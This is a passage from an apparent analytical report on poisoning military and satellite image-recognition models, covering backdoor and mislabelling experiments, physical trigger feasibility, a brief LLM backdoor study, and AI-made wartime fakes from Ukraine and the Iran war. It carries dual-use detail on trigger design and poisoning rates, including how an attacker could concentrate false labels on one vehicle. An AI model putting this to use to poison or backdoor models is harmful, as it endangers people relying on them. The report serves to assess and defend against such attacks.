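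Those were simple classifiers with random errors spread over ten classes. The TNO results are probably a better guide to detectors, if the patch did contribute little. With 20% of the images mislabelled, all in favour of one class, YOLOv10's F1 score fell from 94.9 to between 87.9 and 92.2.

An attacker who wanted a detector to misidentify one type of vehicle would concentrate the false labels on that vehicle. If an archive of five million frames contained 10,000 frames of one type of launcher, mislabelling 5,000 of them would affect only 0.1% of the archive but would give the detector as many wrong examples of the launcher as right ones. The average score over all classes might hardly change, but recall for the launcher would fall if the test labels were correct. None of the detector experiments described here tested concentrated mislabelling.

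*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a label-only backdoor that works at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The attacker first trains an image generator to make two versions of each picture that differ in a feature unrelated to the class, such as background colour. A second network learns to tell the two versions apart, then scores the real training images by how strongly they show the feature. The attacker gives the highest-scoring images the target label. Later, the generator adds the feature to any picture the attacker wants the model to misread.

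At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack's success rate was 98.5% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, but 45.9% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Both results are for classifiers that give one name to a whole picture. The success rate was about 70% on photographs with several labels each, which are closer to a detector's task, at a poisoning rate of 5%.

The low rate requires the attacker to run the picture through the generator before the model receives it. Liezenga and colleagues consider such access unrealistic for military systems, which have strict cybersecurity. A feature found by the generator may also be impossible to recreate in front of a camera, unlike a person under an umbrella.

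### Altered images with correct labels

Clean-label attacks would survive relabelling, but there is little evidence that they work on detectors. Dunnett and colleagues re-tested one such attack, Align, which adds triggers to the background of training images. The labels remain correct because there is no object where the triggers are. The detector learns to associate the trigger with empty background and later overlooks objects that carry it.

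On COCO, the original version of Align hid 32 to 38% of marked objects. When Dunnett and colleagues varied the size of the triggers, it hid 55 to 80%. The most successful case also lowered the detector's mAP on clean images from 50.4 to 38.5, which would probably make a developer suspicious.

Classifiers are easier to attack in this way. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a faint pattern of alternating lighter and darker pixels to pictures of the target class. To choose the pattern, they maximised *δ*ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹*δ*, which measures how much a change *δ* stands out from the normal variation between images, while limiting how much each pixel could change. Here **Σ** describes how pixel values in natural images vary together. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so a pattern that alternates at every pixel is extremely unusual.

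On CIFAR-10, altering 20 of 50,000 images gave a success rate of up to 95.7%. But the attacker again has to add the pattern to the images the trained model receives. Resizing would probably blur such a fine pattern, and a camera might not record it.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, tried to make a classifier misread one particular car without any trigger. They worked out how the model's parameters would change if it trained on pictures of that car with the wrong label. They then made tiny changes to other, correctly labelled training pictures to push the parameters in a similar way. An older version of the method worked mainly for views close to the ones the attacker had used. The new version raised the success rate on cars seen from different angles by 19.5 percentage points, and had a 55% success rate in a test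 with varying backgrounds and light.

This attack would suit somebody who wanted to protect one type of vehicle, since nobody would have to mark it. However, the attacker needs to know the training images and have a suitable model for calculating the changes. An outsider has neither for a closed military archive. A detector would also have to locate the car, which these classifiers did not do.

### Share or absolute number

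A poisoning rate measured on one dataset is hard to apply to a dataset of a different size. If the share of poisoned images determines success, an attack that needs 30% would require 1.5 million poisoned frames in an archive of five million, the size of the Avengers Labs collection. If the absolute number matters instead, a few hundred might be enough. The table shows both possibilities for some of these experiments. The first experiment in the table did not clearly produce a backdoor, and the last two attacked classifiers rather than detectors.

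| Experiment | Poisoning rate | Images poisoned in the experiment | The same share of 5 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liezenga and colleagues, all vehicles misnamed | 30% | At most 437 | 1.5 million |
| Chan and colleagues, false object, VOC | 10% | About 500 | 500,000 |
| Luo and colleagues, objects missed | 5% | About 5,900 | 250,000 |
| Zhao and colleagues, lowest rate with stable success | 0.9% | About 1,065 | 45,000 |
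| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | About 45 | 5,000 |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.04% | 20 | 2,000 |

For language models, there is good evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor in every model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

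The earlier example of the truck and the tank suggests why this could also apply to images. Only the marked pictures contained the white square, so only they affected the parameter *b*, and ten times as many clean pictures would not have offset their effect. Plain mislabelling is different because every correctly labelled tank counteracts the tanks labelled "truck", so the share of mislabelled pictures within the class should matter more. An arrangement such as a person under an umbrella probably works like mislabelling, since any examples the attacker leaves alone will counteract the false ones.

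None of the detector studies described here added the same number of poisoned images to datasets of different sizes, which would test whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned images or their share of the dataset. Zhao and colleagues varied the poisoning rate but used only COCO, so their threshold could equally well be 0.9% or roughly 1,000 images. Chan and colleagues used datasets of different sizes but kept the rate the same. Their false-object attack worked almost perfectly on both VOC and COCO, which fits either explanation if even the smaller number of poisoned images was more than enough.

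The classifier experiments suggest that other factors matter too. Xu and colleagues poisoned nearly the same number of images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets of equal size, but the success rate on CIFAR-100 was less than half that on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues needed only 20 images for CIFAR-10, or 0.4% of the target class. For a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, they used 520 images, around 40% of the target class, and the success rate was a little over 83% even with a stronger pattern.

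A thousand poisoned frames would be 0.02% of a five-million-frame archive, and a single labeller could plausibly falsify that many. Falsifying 45,000 unnoticed would be much harder. These researchers poisoned collections of separate photographs, whereas a thousand frames from one drone flight may show the same vehicle from almost the same angle and would probably teach a detector much less.

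## Laboratory attacks on satellite and aerial image models

The detectors in these experiments learned mostly from ground-level photographs. Far fewer researchers have tried to poison satellite and aerial image models, and most of those attacked classifiers that assign one label to a whole scene. geoLab, at William & Mary in Virginia, began its *Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP)* in 2019. It considers such models a critical part of national security but writes that relatively little is known about how vulnerable they are.

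### How images from above differ

Objects look small from orbit. The table gives the size of a mark three metres across in images of different sharpness.

| Images | Width of ground in one pixel | Pixels the mark covers |
|---|---|---|
| Vaihingen, an aerial dataset | 0.09 m | About 33 by 33 |
| xView and UC Merced | 0.3 m | 10 by 10 |
| Satellite images like Planet's daily ones | About 3 m | 1 |
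| Sentinel-2, Europe's optical satellites, at their sharpest | 10 m | 9% of one |

A mark 3 metres square is 10 pixels wide and covers 100 pixels in an image at 0.3 metres per pixel. At 3 metres per pixel, it fills one pixel, and only if it lines up with the pixel grid. A single pixel has no shape, so a model could learn only that the spot is unusually bright or oddly coloured, which is also true of many harmless objects. Low resolution makes a physical trigger much harder to use, but it also makes false labels harder to catch, because an annotator may be unable to tell a truck from a missile launcher when either is only a few pixels long.

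The view from above also has mixed effects. A mark on a flat roof faces the camera on nearly every pass, but a mark on a vehicle can appear at any rotation because vehicles can point in any direction.

Many satellites record more bands, or ranges of wavelengths, than the red, green and blue of an ordinary photograph, and some of these bands are in the infrared. An attacker who edits only an infrared band leaves the colour picture on the annotator's screen unchanged. Making such a trigger on the ground is harder, because the material has to reflect the right amount of light in each band, and paint that looks white may be dark in the infrared.

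Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture from the echoes of radio pulses. An object's brightness depends on its shape, its material and the direction of the radar, so a painted square would barely show. SAR pictures are also full of speckle, a grainy noise that easily hides small edits to a file.

Satellite orbits are predictable, so an army can display or cover a mark for a particular pass. Because the time and place of an image are normally recorded, a developer can find another company's image of the same place and compare the two. An army could get one mark into many training images over repeated passes without breaking into any computer system, but those images would be very similar, and a mark that suddenly appears between two passes may attract attention.

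The ship labels in FUSAR-Ship, a Chinese radar dataset, came from matching satellite images by time and place with AIS, the identity and position messages that ships broadcast. A ship that broadcast a false type as the satellite passed over could, in principle, cause its own image to be mislabeled.

### A white square and a hidden pattern

*Deep Learning from Space* (2022), Brewer's William & Mary dissertation, describes backdoor tests done with Jason Lin and Dan Runfola. Later researchers regard these as the first such tests on overhead images. The team put a 25-by-25-pixel white square in the corner of some training images and changed those images' labels. Some of the images came from UC Merced, a public dataset of scenes such as harbours, runways and car parks, and others showed roads labelled by quality. The model used with the UC Merced images was VGG-16, an older image classifier, according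 to the review *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022).

The attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100%, depending strongly on which classes the team combined and on features common in satellite images. This may be because, unlike in the earlier truck and tank example, many unpoisoned images contain something like the trigger. Overhead images often show white roofs, and correctly labeled examples train the model not to rely on a white square to determine the class. An average success rate would therefore be a poor guide to how well an attack would work on a particular pair, such as getting the model to mistake launchers for trucks.

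A UC Merced image is 256 pixels wide, or about 77 metres on the ground. At that scale, the white square would be 7.5 metres wide, roughly twice the width of a tank. The images are aerial photographs from the US Geological Survey, although researchers often describe experiments on them as attacks on satellite models.

Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, repeated the white-square attack and compared it with a trigger that is hard to see. A wavelet transform splits a picture into a coarse version, containing broad areas of light and dark, and separate layers of fine detail. The attacker splits both the training picture and a trigger image in this way and mixes the two coarse versions:

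new coarse value = 0.6 × picture + 0.4 × trigger

An area with a brightness of 100 in the picture and 150 in the trigger becomes 120. The attacker then restores the picture's fine detail, so the edges of roofs and roads stay sharp. The version that worked best on whole scenes used a collage of vertical strips from ten kinds of scene as the trigger.

The team poisoned 30% of the training images and changed each one's label to the next class in the list. If the list is alphabetical, "airplane" becomes "baseball diamond". The table gives the results for four classifiers. AID is a larger dataset of scenes from Google Earth.

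| Trigger | Dataset | Attack success rate | Change in accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | UC Merced | 45–86% | Down 3.9–13.9 points |
| White square | AID | 94–99.6% | Down 0.3–1.9 points |
| Wavelet, strips | UC Merced | 88–92% | Down 1.7–3.4 points |
| Wavelet, strips | AID | 97–98% | Up 0.1 to down 2.1 points |

These success rates count any wrong answer, including mistakes the model would have made anyway. On UC Merced, the weakest of the four classifiers was wrong about 10% of the time without poisoning. The rates also do not measure how often the attacker could make the model give a particular wrong answer.

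The white square worked much better on AID than on UC Merced, although the poisoning rate was the same. AID had 5,000 training images and UC Merced only 1,050, so AID's training set contained 1,500 poisoned images and UC Merced's contained 315. The difference may mean that the number of poisoned images matters as well as their share, but the datasets also differ in classes and resolution.

Dräger and colleagues also attacked models that assign a class to every pixel, a task closer to object detection than classifying whole scenes. One of the datasets, Zurich Summer, contains QuickBird satellite images with 0.62-metre pixels. A second version of the wavelet trigger, which averages ten scenes instead of cutting them into strips, caused errors in 87 to 90% of the pixels. The white square caused errors in only 9 to 31%, and the lower figures may be little more than ordinary errors. But the team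 had only 15 training images, all of one city in one month, which they cut into smaller pieces.

A military analyst could use a scene classifier to pick out airfields or harbours from a huge area, and a backdoor might remove a site from that list. The wavelet trigger is poorly suited to this attack because it covers the whole picture. To recreate it on the ground, an army would have to change the brightness of every broad area in the scene. In practice, an attacker would have to edit each image file before the model received it. Anyone with that much access to a military system could probably do damage in simpler ways.

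### Triggers in selected bands

In *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2024), Islam, Wu and colleagues used EuroSat, a dataset of about 27,000 Sentinel-2 images with 13 bands and ten kinds of land cover. They put a bright square in the bottom right corner of 10% of the training images and relabelled those images "river". Squares from 2 by 2 to 10 by 10 pixels all had a 100% attack success rate when placed in every band. A simple network's accuracy on clean images was 0.93 without poisoning and between 0.91 and 0.93 with it.

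They then tried hiding the trigger in only some of the bands. To choose them, they gave a clean model one band at a time, with the others set to zero, and calculated which parts of the image the model relied on to recognise a river. Six bands were important: red, green, blue, two at the edge of the infrared, and one for detecting cirrus (thin, high clouds). Whether the trigger was in these six bands or the other seven, the attack succeeded 99 to 100% of the time, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Automated defences did worst against the trigger in the six important bands.

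A person could see that version, though, because it includes red, green and blue. A trigger in the other seven bands would be far less visible in an ordinary colour picture, so combining the two kinds of check would be more effective than relying on either alone.

EuroSat's pixels are ten metres wide, so the trigger squares would measure between 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 metres on the ground. Some of them could not appear in a genuine image. Sentinel-2 records three of its bands, including the cirrus band, with 60-metre pixels, and EuroSat stores every band on the same 10-metre grid. The sensor could not resolve a sharp 20-metre square in those three bands. The cirrus band also normally picks up almost nothing from the ground, because water vapour absorbs light at that wavelength.

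The same study includes brief tests on Sat-4 and Sat-6, two aerial datasets with one-metre pixels and four bands. The attack also succeeded 100% of the time on these, even with a square of 2 by 2 pixels. That is two metres wide on the ground, a mark an army could easily paint. But the classes were categories such as trees, grassland and buildings, and the square was always in the same corner of the image.

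Islam and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the model for a customer, for example as an outsourcing company, and can adjust every setting. The attack needs only altered images and labels, so a data supplier might also be able to carry it out. But the researchers concede that getting poisoned datasets to victims "poses a significant challenge in practice", especially as most models of this kind undergo close scrutiny.

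### Radar pictures of military vehicles

Researchers have tested poisoning on radar images of real military vehicles. MSTAR, a public dataset from two US military research organisations, contains synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of tanks, armoured personnel carriers and other ground vehicles. Each image shows one vehicle in the centre, surrounded by terrain.

Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, altered the terrain and left the vehicles and labels alone. The team included researchers from the German defence electronics company Hensoldt and the German Aerospace Center. They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, used 6,626 for training and kept 2,840 for testing. In every image they replaced one background pixel with the value

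(8 − *y*)/10 × noise,

where *y* is the number of the vehicle's class, from 0 to 7. The pixel was therefore about 0.8 for the first class, 0.7 for the second and so on down to 0.1. The noise changed these values only slightly, and the pixel blended in with the terrain.

A classifier trained on the original images scored 99.05% on clean test images. After training on the altered images, it scored 92.68%, making about 180 more mistakes. In a second test, the team multiplied the background by a faint speckle pattern that differed for each class, and accuracy on clean images fell to 82.18%.

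A developer whose test images came from the same altered collection could easily have missed both attacks, because the two poisoned classifiers scored 99.3% and 99.86% on such images, slightly better than the clean one.

Repeating the attack would require altering the entire dataset, which only its maker, a reseller or an insider could do. But the attack needs no trigger in the field, because the classifier learns to rely on a clue that genuine images lack and so performs worse on them.

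Scharf and colleagues warn that even without poisoning, models trained on MSTAR often learn the terrain instead of the vehicles. If one side's launchers always appear in the same kind of field in a training set, a model may recognise the field. The team's classifier, a tensor network borrowed from quantum physics, clearly lost accuracy when poisoned, although the paper presents it as robust. The stronger result is that the team could inspect the model and see that it relied on the altered pixels. They did not run the same attack on an ordinary neural network.

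Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMo-IABA*, designed a backdoor for radar classifiers. They start with a random set of pixels and random noise, then use a genetic algorithm to repeatedly combine and vary candidate triggers. The algorithm favours triggers that succeed often and change the image little, and a constraint limits the loss of accuracy on clean images. On the MSTAR and FUSAR-Ship datasets, the method was more successful and less visible than five existing attacks across six types of network.

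Such a trigger seems unlikely to exist outside the file, because a real object would have to return exactly the right faint echo at each selected pixel while the speckle around it changed from one pass to the next. Corner reflectors, metal shapes that send radar pulses straight back, are a more plausible physical trigger. Researchers have studied them for evasion, which means fooling radar classifiers that are already trained. Successful evasion does not establish that a reflector would work as a backdoor trigger.

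### Aerial detectors and pretrained satellite models

Finding a vehicle in a large overhead image requires a detector, and attacks designed for overhead detectors are very recent. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the attack in *OOBA* as the first of this kind. They developed it with drones in mind and tested it on the DIOR dataset and on NWPU VHR-10, whose classes include aircraft, ships and bridges.

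The attack can change an object's class or shift its bounding box. A tiny object gives a detector few pixels to associate with the trigger, but Huang and colleagues found that the extra background inside a shifted box helps the detector learn the backdoor. Overhead images suit this method because they contain a lot of empty ground. The team reports better results than earlier attacks.

A shifted box seems less useful for hiding an object than a deleted box, since the operator still sees an alert close to the object. A shift could matter more if software used the centre of the box to aim a weapon or calculate coordinates. A ten-pixel shift is 3 metres on the ground at 0.3 metres per pixel, but 30 metres at 3 metres per pixel.

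Developers increasingly start from a large model already trained on satellite images. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) describes models pretrained on huge, varied image collections from around the world. A user can adapt one with a small set of private labels, which keeps sensitive data and the purpose of the work confidential. But this adaptation would not necessarily remove a backdoor learned earlier, as the fine-tuning test in *BadDet* showed.

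Large vision models often learn from unlabelled images, for instance by filling in missing parts. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) warns that attackers could upload poisoned datasets for this kind of training. Relabelling would not help because there are no labels to correct. The warning concerns vision models in general, and there seem to be no published experiments that poison the pretraining of a large satellite model. Many such models learn from Sentinel-2 and American Landsat images supplied by public agencies. An outsider would find these much harder to alter at the source than a web page, although somebody could still tamper with a copy repackaged by a third party.

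### From the ground to the finished image

Brewer's, Dräger's and Islam's teams all edited image files. The image of a physical trigger would have to pass through a satellite's optics and several stages of processing, so a model trained on a perfect digital square might not recognise it.

The first difficulty is that a mark on the ground may not line up with the satellite's pixels. Suppose the ground has a brightness of 50 and a three-metre square white mark has a brightness of 250. If the mark lines up with one three-metre pixel, the satellite records 250. If it is centred where four pixels meet, each pixel records 50 + 200/4 = 100, and the mark becomes a faint smudge. At 0.3 metres per pixel, only the edges would blur, so the square would remain recognisable.

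WorldView-3, which supplied the images for xView, records greyscale at about 0.3 metres per pixel but colour at only about 1.2 metres. The three-metre mark is therefore only two or three pixels wide in each colour band, and pan-sharpening cannot recover the missing colour detail.

A large white square should survive atmospheric correction, but a trigger that depends on exact values in several bands might not. When the image is fitted to a map, each new pixel is calculated from its neighbours, which softens fine patterns, and compression may remove them altogether. Dräger's wavelet trigger would probably survive these steps better because it consists of broad areas of light and dark, but it is also the hardest to build.

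The developer then cuts the image into tiles. The white squares in these experiments sit in the corner of a file, but a mark on the ground may land anywhere in a tile or be split between two, and whoever places it cannot know where the developer will cut. A backdoor tied to one position would therefore rarely activate, as in the *DETOUR* test with a corner patch.

Many digital triggers for detectors that use laser scanners also fail in the real world. The study *MOBA* attributes this to differences in how materials reflect the laser, and accounts for the material's properties when designing the trigger. An attack on a satellite model would need the same kind of work for every band, and a test with a real satellite pass.

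Low-flying drones avoid much of the resolution problem. A one-metre mark is about 11 pixels wide at nine centimetres per pixel, the resolution of the Vaihingen aerial images. False labels avoid the problem entirely because they can make a model worse at recognising a vehicle without any mark on the ground. The overhead experiments concentrated on triggers and altered backgrounds, so they provide little evidence of how many false labels an attacker would need.

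## Fakes and staged scenes observed in these sources

In the experiments described so far, researchers made the manipulated images themselves and put them into the training set. Some manipulated images from outside laboratories have also turned up where developers look for training data. The best-documented recent ones are Russian videos of soldiers raising flags in Ukrainian villages and fake satellite pictures from the 2026 war between Iran, Israel and the United States.

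### Flag-raising videos from Ukraine

Analysts who map the front line in Ukraine from public sources depend on video. If a clip shows Russian soldiers in a village, and the houses and roads match satellite pictures of that village, the clip is evidence that the soldiers got there. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), a study by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, describes how Russian forces have exploited this method since at least September 2025. Soldiers slip into a place their army doesn't hold and raise a flag as conspicuously as possible. The soldiers, flag and location are real, but the scene gives the false impression that Russia controls the place.

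In June 2026 Russian sources began producing such scenes without sending anyone. ISW found at least 35 videos posted between 1 June and 30 August that it suspected had been altered with AI, including at least eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. The makers start with genuine footage of a settlement, which ISW thinks they probably film for this purpose, and use a video generator to add a soldier with a flag. Detection software pointed to two publicly available generators, OpenAI's Sora and ByteDance's Seedance.

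Because the background is real, anyone who checks the location will find the right village. Some bloggers supply a map. They also mix altered clips with genuine ones, and they pan, zoom or cut away so that viewers see the added figure only briefly. Mistakes still expose many of the fakes. In a video from Bilyi Kolodyaz in the Kharkiv region, posted on 27 July, the soldier has impossible proportions and suddenly disappears. In another, from August, a flag melts into a roof.

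Commercial detection software flagged at least 10 of the 35 videos as AI-altered with high confidence. Analysts judged the other 25 mainly by eye. ISW believes the true total is higher than 10 because the software misses some alterations that a trained observer can plainly see. But ISW doesn't report how often the software wrongly flags genuine footage, so even the figure of 10 is an estimate.

ISW attributes the videos to several Russian military bloggers and a minority of units, and sees no sign of a centralised or standard military practice. At least ten regiments and brigades appear in them. Some units may want to persuade their superiors that they have met a deadline. One blogger, Voin DV, credited the 36th Motorised Rifle Brigade with taking seven settlements more than ten kilometres ahead of the Russian front line. According to one source that covers Russia's northern group of forces,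 the group's commander dismissed the commanders of the regiment and battalion involved after the Bilyi Kolodyaz video came out. If true, the dismissals are evidence against a centrally run programme.

It is unclear how grassroots the effort is, though. The Telegram channel of Russia's 3rd Combined Arms Army posted at least two of the suspected videos, and others came from the defence ministry and the state news agency TASS. On 27 August the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, announced the capture of Pyskunivka, a village for which the software flagged several scenes as altered. ISW describes the effort as grassroots but also calls the footage part of a "deliberate cognitive warfare campaign", and the two descriptions are hard to reconcile. Perhaps units and bloggers make the videos and officials use the ones that suit them. The study does not document any order to make them.

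ISW interprets the videos as propaganda and as a way for units to hide poor performance. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone made them to mislead a recognition model.

### Satellite fakes from the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and at US bases in the Gulf. In the first two weeks, the New York Times found more than 110 different AI-generated pictures and videos about the war, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*.

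The best-known fake satellite imagery came from the Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state. It posted two pictures on X that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian strike destroyed it. Fact-checkers soon debunked them.

Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, a fact check for the Australian news agency AAP, matched the "before" picture to a Google Maps image of the US Fifth Fleet's base in Manama, Bahrain. DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced it to a Google Earth capture from 10 February 2025. Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, reported for the news agency AFP that a row of cars was in the same position in the authentic image and the manipulated one. The cars would hardly have stayed there for more than a year and through an attack, so somebody must have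 made the "after" picture from the "before" picture.

The "after" picture also showed buildings at the top and bottom that were not in the "before" picture. Google's detection tool found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's image generators add, and reported that "all or part" of the picture came from Google AI.

Finally, Summers compared the picture with genuine satellite images of the base. Iran had hit the base and damaged the white dome visible in the fake, but the details of the real damage were different. Someone who checked only whether the Manama base had been damaged would have found that it had, and might have accepted the picture.

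Other fakes from early 2026 failed for different reasons. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check* for the site Lead Stories, examined a second picture of the supposedly destroyed radar in Qatar. DW and Chopra describe the rest of those listed in the table.

| What the picture claimed to show | What gave it away | What the checkers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| The wrecked radar in Qatar | One octagonal antenna, where the real radar has three circular ones | An older satellite image and a drawing published in 2017 |
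| Burning oil fields in Qatar | A visible watermark from Google's Gemini; smoke that looked wrong for a view from orbit | General knowledge of satellite images |
| Explosions at Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery | Repeated smoke plumes, all at nearly the same stage | An older satellite image |
| A strike on an aircraft outline painted on the ground in Iran | Nonsensical coordinates; a SynthID watermark | Nothing further |
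| A burning passenger terminal at Niamey airport, Niger | The satellite company Vantor's own pictures contradicted it | A new satellite image |

The refinery picture carried the name of MizarVision, a real satellite-intelligence company in Shanghai. An impostor had opened an account on X in January, copied the company's logo and posted pictures with its watermark. MizarVision publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat, and said in February that accounts in its name on X were fake. A developer who collects pictures by company name and treats a logo as proof of origin could be fooled by such an account.

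The picture of the painted aircraft is a fake photograph of a decoy. It was meant to suggest that Iran had tricked its attackers into bombing a painted image.

ISW warns that Russian sources may turn to altered satellite images. It notes that a Google Earth tool called Nano Banana lets users change satellite pictures by typing a request. Users appear to have got around the tool's terms of use to make fake pictures of military sites.

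### Fakes in commercial photo libraries

All of these satellite fakes appeared on social media, where a cautious developer might expect them. Commercial photo libraries seem safer because agencies select the pictures and supply captions and credits.

In 2026 several German and Dutch news organisations discovered that they had published AI-generated or AI-altered pictures from Iran that reputable agencies had sold them. DW reports that *Der Spiegel* got its picture through the photo libraries dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago. All three had received the material from the French agency Abaca Press, which had taken it from SalamPix, an agency in Iran. According to The Decoder, an Iranian photographer admitted passing on images from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards without saying where they came from.

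The forensics company Neuramancer examined five SalamPix images and judged three probably AI-generated. One was an aerial photograph of an Iranian aircraft carrier, The Decoder reports. The Dutch agency ANP blocked about 1,000 SalamPix images, and the German agencies then blocked SalamPix too, according to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*. Many of those 1,000 images may have been genuine, since ANP blocked them because it no longer trusted the supplier.

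The fake aircraft carrier image is the most relevant one in this section for anyone who trains ship detectors. It showed a warship from above and reached picture desks through companies that supply news pictures. Somebody assembling a dataset of Iranian ships from news photographs in early 2026, much as Zhousidun's maker did with destroyers, could easily have included the SalamPix picture. There is no evidence that anyone did, but blocking the picture later would not have removed it from a dataset that already contained it.

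Each library could truthfully name the agency that had supplied the picture, but the problem lay further back.

### Withheld satellite images

While these fakes circulated, genuine satellite pictures of the region became harder to get. Planet Labs, whose satellites photograph most of the Earth's land every day, imposed its restrictions in stages, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. On 6 March the company began delaying new pictures of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. On 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran.

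On 4 April Planet went further and withheld the pictures indefinitely (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). The policy was retroactive to 9 March, and the company would release individual pictures only for urgent needs or in the public interest. Planet said it was complying with a US government request to all satellite imagery providers. Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, but it limited access to parts of the region under its own rules.

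The stated purpose was to stop Iran from using the pictures to choose targets. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used any American company's pictures, and one researcher it interviewed argued that a two-week delay would have been enough. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) cites a former US official who said Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places.

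Planet lifted the restriction at the start of July, when it released about 250,000 high-resolution images taken from 9 March onward, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) treats this as the end of the embargo, but Militarnyi, summarising a New York Times opinion piece in November, describes access as only partially restored.

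The restrictions did not prevent the exposure of the Tehran Times picture. AAP published its check on 3 March, before the first delay, and the decisive comparison was with a picture from 2025. Old pictures can show that somebody has copied a scene or invented a building, but not whether a site is still intact. Only the Niamey fake in the table required a new picture to settle that. If someone had posted a careful fake of a Gulf base in May, with no watermark and no copied cars, outside investigators would have had much less to check it against. In GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), Bellingcat's head of research said that without recent pictures the group had to qualify its findings more carefully.

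When The Washington Post wanted to count the damage to US bases, the best recent pictures were those released by Iranian state-affiliated media. The reporters laid them over Planet's older images and over newer, coarser ones from the European Copernicus programme. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that they located 128 Iranian pictures and checked 109 of them against images from Copernicus's Sentinel-2 satellites. The pictures appeared to be genuine, although they came from a hostile source and a state-aligned Iranian newspaper was posting a fake at the same time.

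This check was good enough to establish whether buildings had been hit, but it would be a poor guard against poisoning. A tank would fill less than half of one Sentinel-2 pixel, so if Iran had edited a few vehicles into or out of those pictures, the comparison would probably not have revealed it.

The US armed forces presumably kept their access to Planet's pictures. Civilian developers lost theirs for almost four months, and those who needed recent images of the Gulf had to get them from other companies, resellers or whatever was circulating online. They can now compare most of what they collected with the pictures released in July, if they recorded the place and date.

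### What a model might learn from a fake

Propagandists use pictures to make claims about events, such as "Russia holds this village" or "Iran destroyed this radar". An object detector does not learn these claims, and its labels can be correct even when the claims are false.

An annotator labeling footage of a staged flag-raising would draw a box around the man and write "soldier". The label is true, and the frame is a useful example of a soldier seen from above. It would mislead only a model meant to learn who controls a place. In an AI-altered video the soldier doesn't exist, but the labeled frame would still train the detector to recognize roughly what a soldier looks like. A figure with impossible proportions is a bad example of a soldier, much like a poor computer rendering, but it doesn't train the detector to label soldiers as something else.

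The videos would also supply few frames. If each of the 35 showed the added soldier for five seconds at 30 frames a second, together they would yield 5,250 frames, most of them nearly identical. That is about 0.1% of a collection the size of Avengers Labs'. The videos would also have no obvious way into that collection, because most of it comes from DELTA. A company that builds its own dataset from combat footage on Telegram is more exposed.

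A false caption acts as a false label for models that learn from captions, but the wartime fakes would be poorly suited to poisoning even these models. The post with the octagonal radar did not name the object, and its caption, translated from Arabic, read "Unfortunately, this is just the beginning." The Revolutionary Guards' claim that named the radar appeared in a separate post with no picture. Fact-checkers then republished several of the fakes on their own pages with captions identifying them as false, so a web scraper may collect the correction along with the fake.

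Damage assessment is the main exception. Some models compare pictures of the same place before and after an attack and classify each building as intact or destroyed, so a propaganda claim that a site was destroyed can also serve as its training label. The Tehran Times pair is already in this before-and-after format. A developer who believed it would label the site "destroyed" and train the model to classify invented debris as destruction. One pair would have little effect on a large dataset, but real pictures of wrecked radars are rare, and a handful of fakes might matter in a small specialised dataset.

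A fake can enter training data by accident and do some harm. It would count as poisoning only if someone meant to mislead the model, and nobody has shown that intention behind any of these pictures. Their makers wanted as many people as possible to see them. Someone who wanted to poison a dataset would prefer pictures that attract no attention, such as an ordinary truck in a field with one detail changed.

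Fact-checks are a bad way to look for poisoning because fact-checkers examine pictures that spread widely with dramatic claims attached, such as the Tehran Times post, which had more than 950,000 views. A few hundred unremarkable vehicle photographs with slightly altered pixels would never reach a fact-checker. The detection tools that flagged the wartime fakes also look for signs of AI generation, which hand-edited or mislabelled photographs may not have.

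### A published list of real-world cases

Hershkovitz's primer for the Institute for National Security Studies covers military systems in its chapter on national security and lists four "prominent real-world" cases of data poisoning. None of them counts here as a confirmed case, which would require evidence that an attacker deliberately manipulated training data and that a military recognition model learned the intended error.

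| Case | What happened | A real attack? | What the model handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users fed abusive messages to a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations | Yes | Text |
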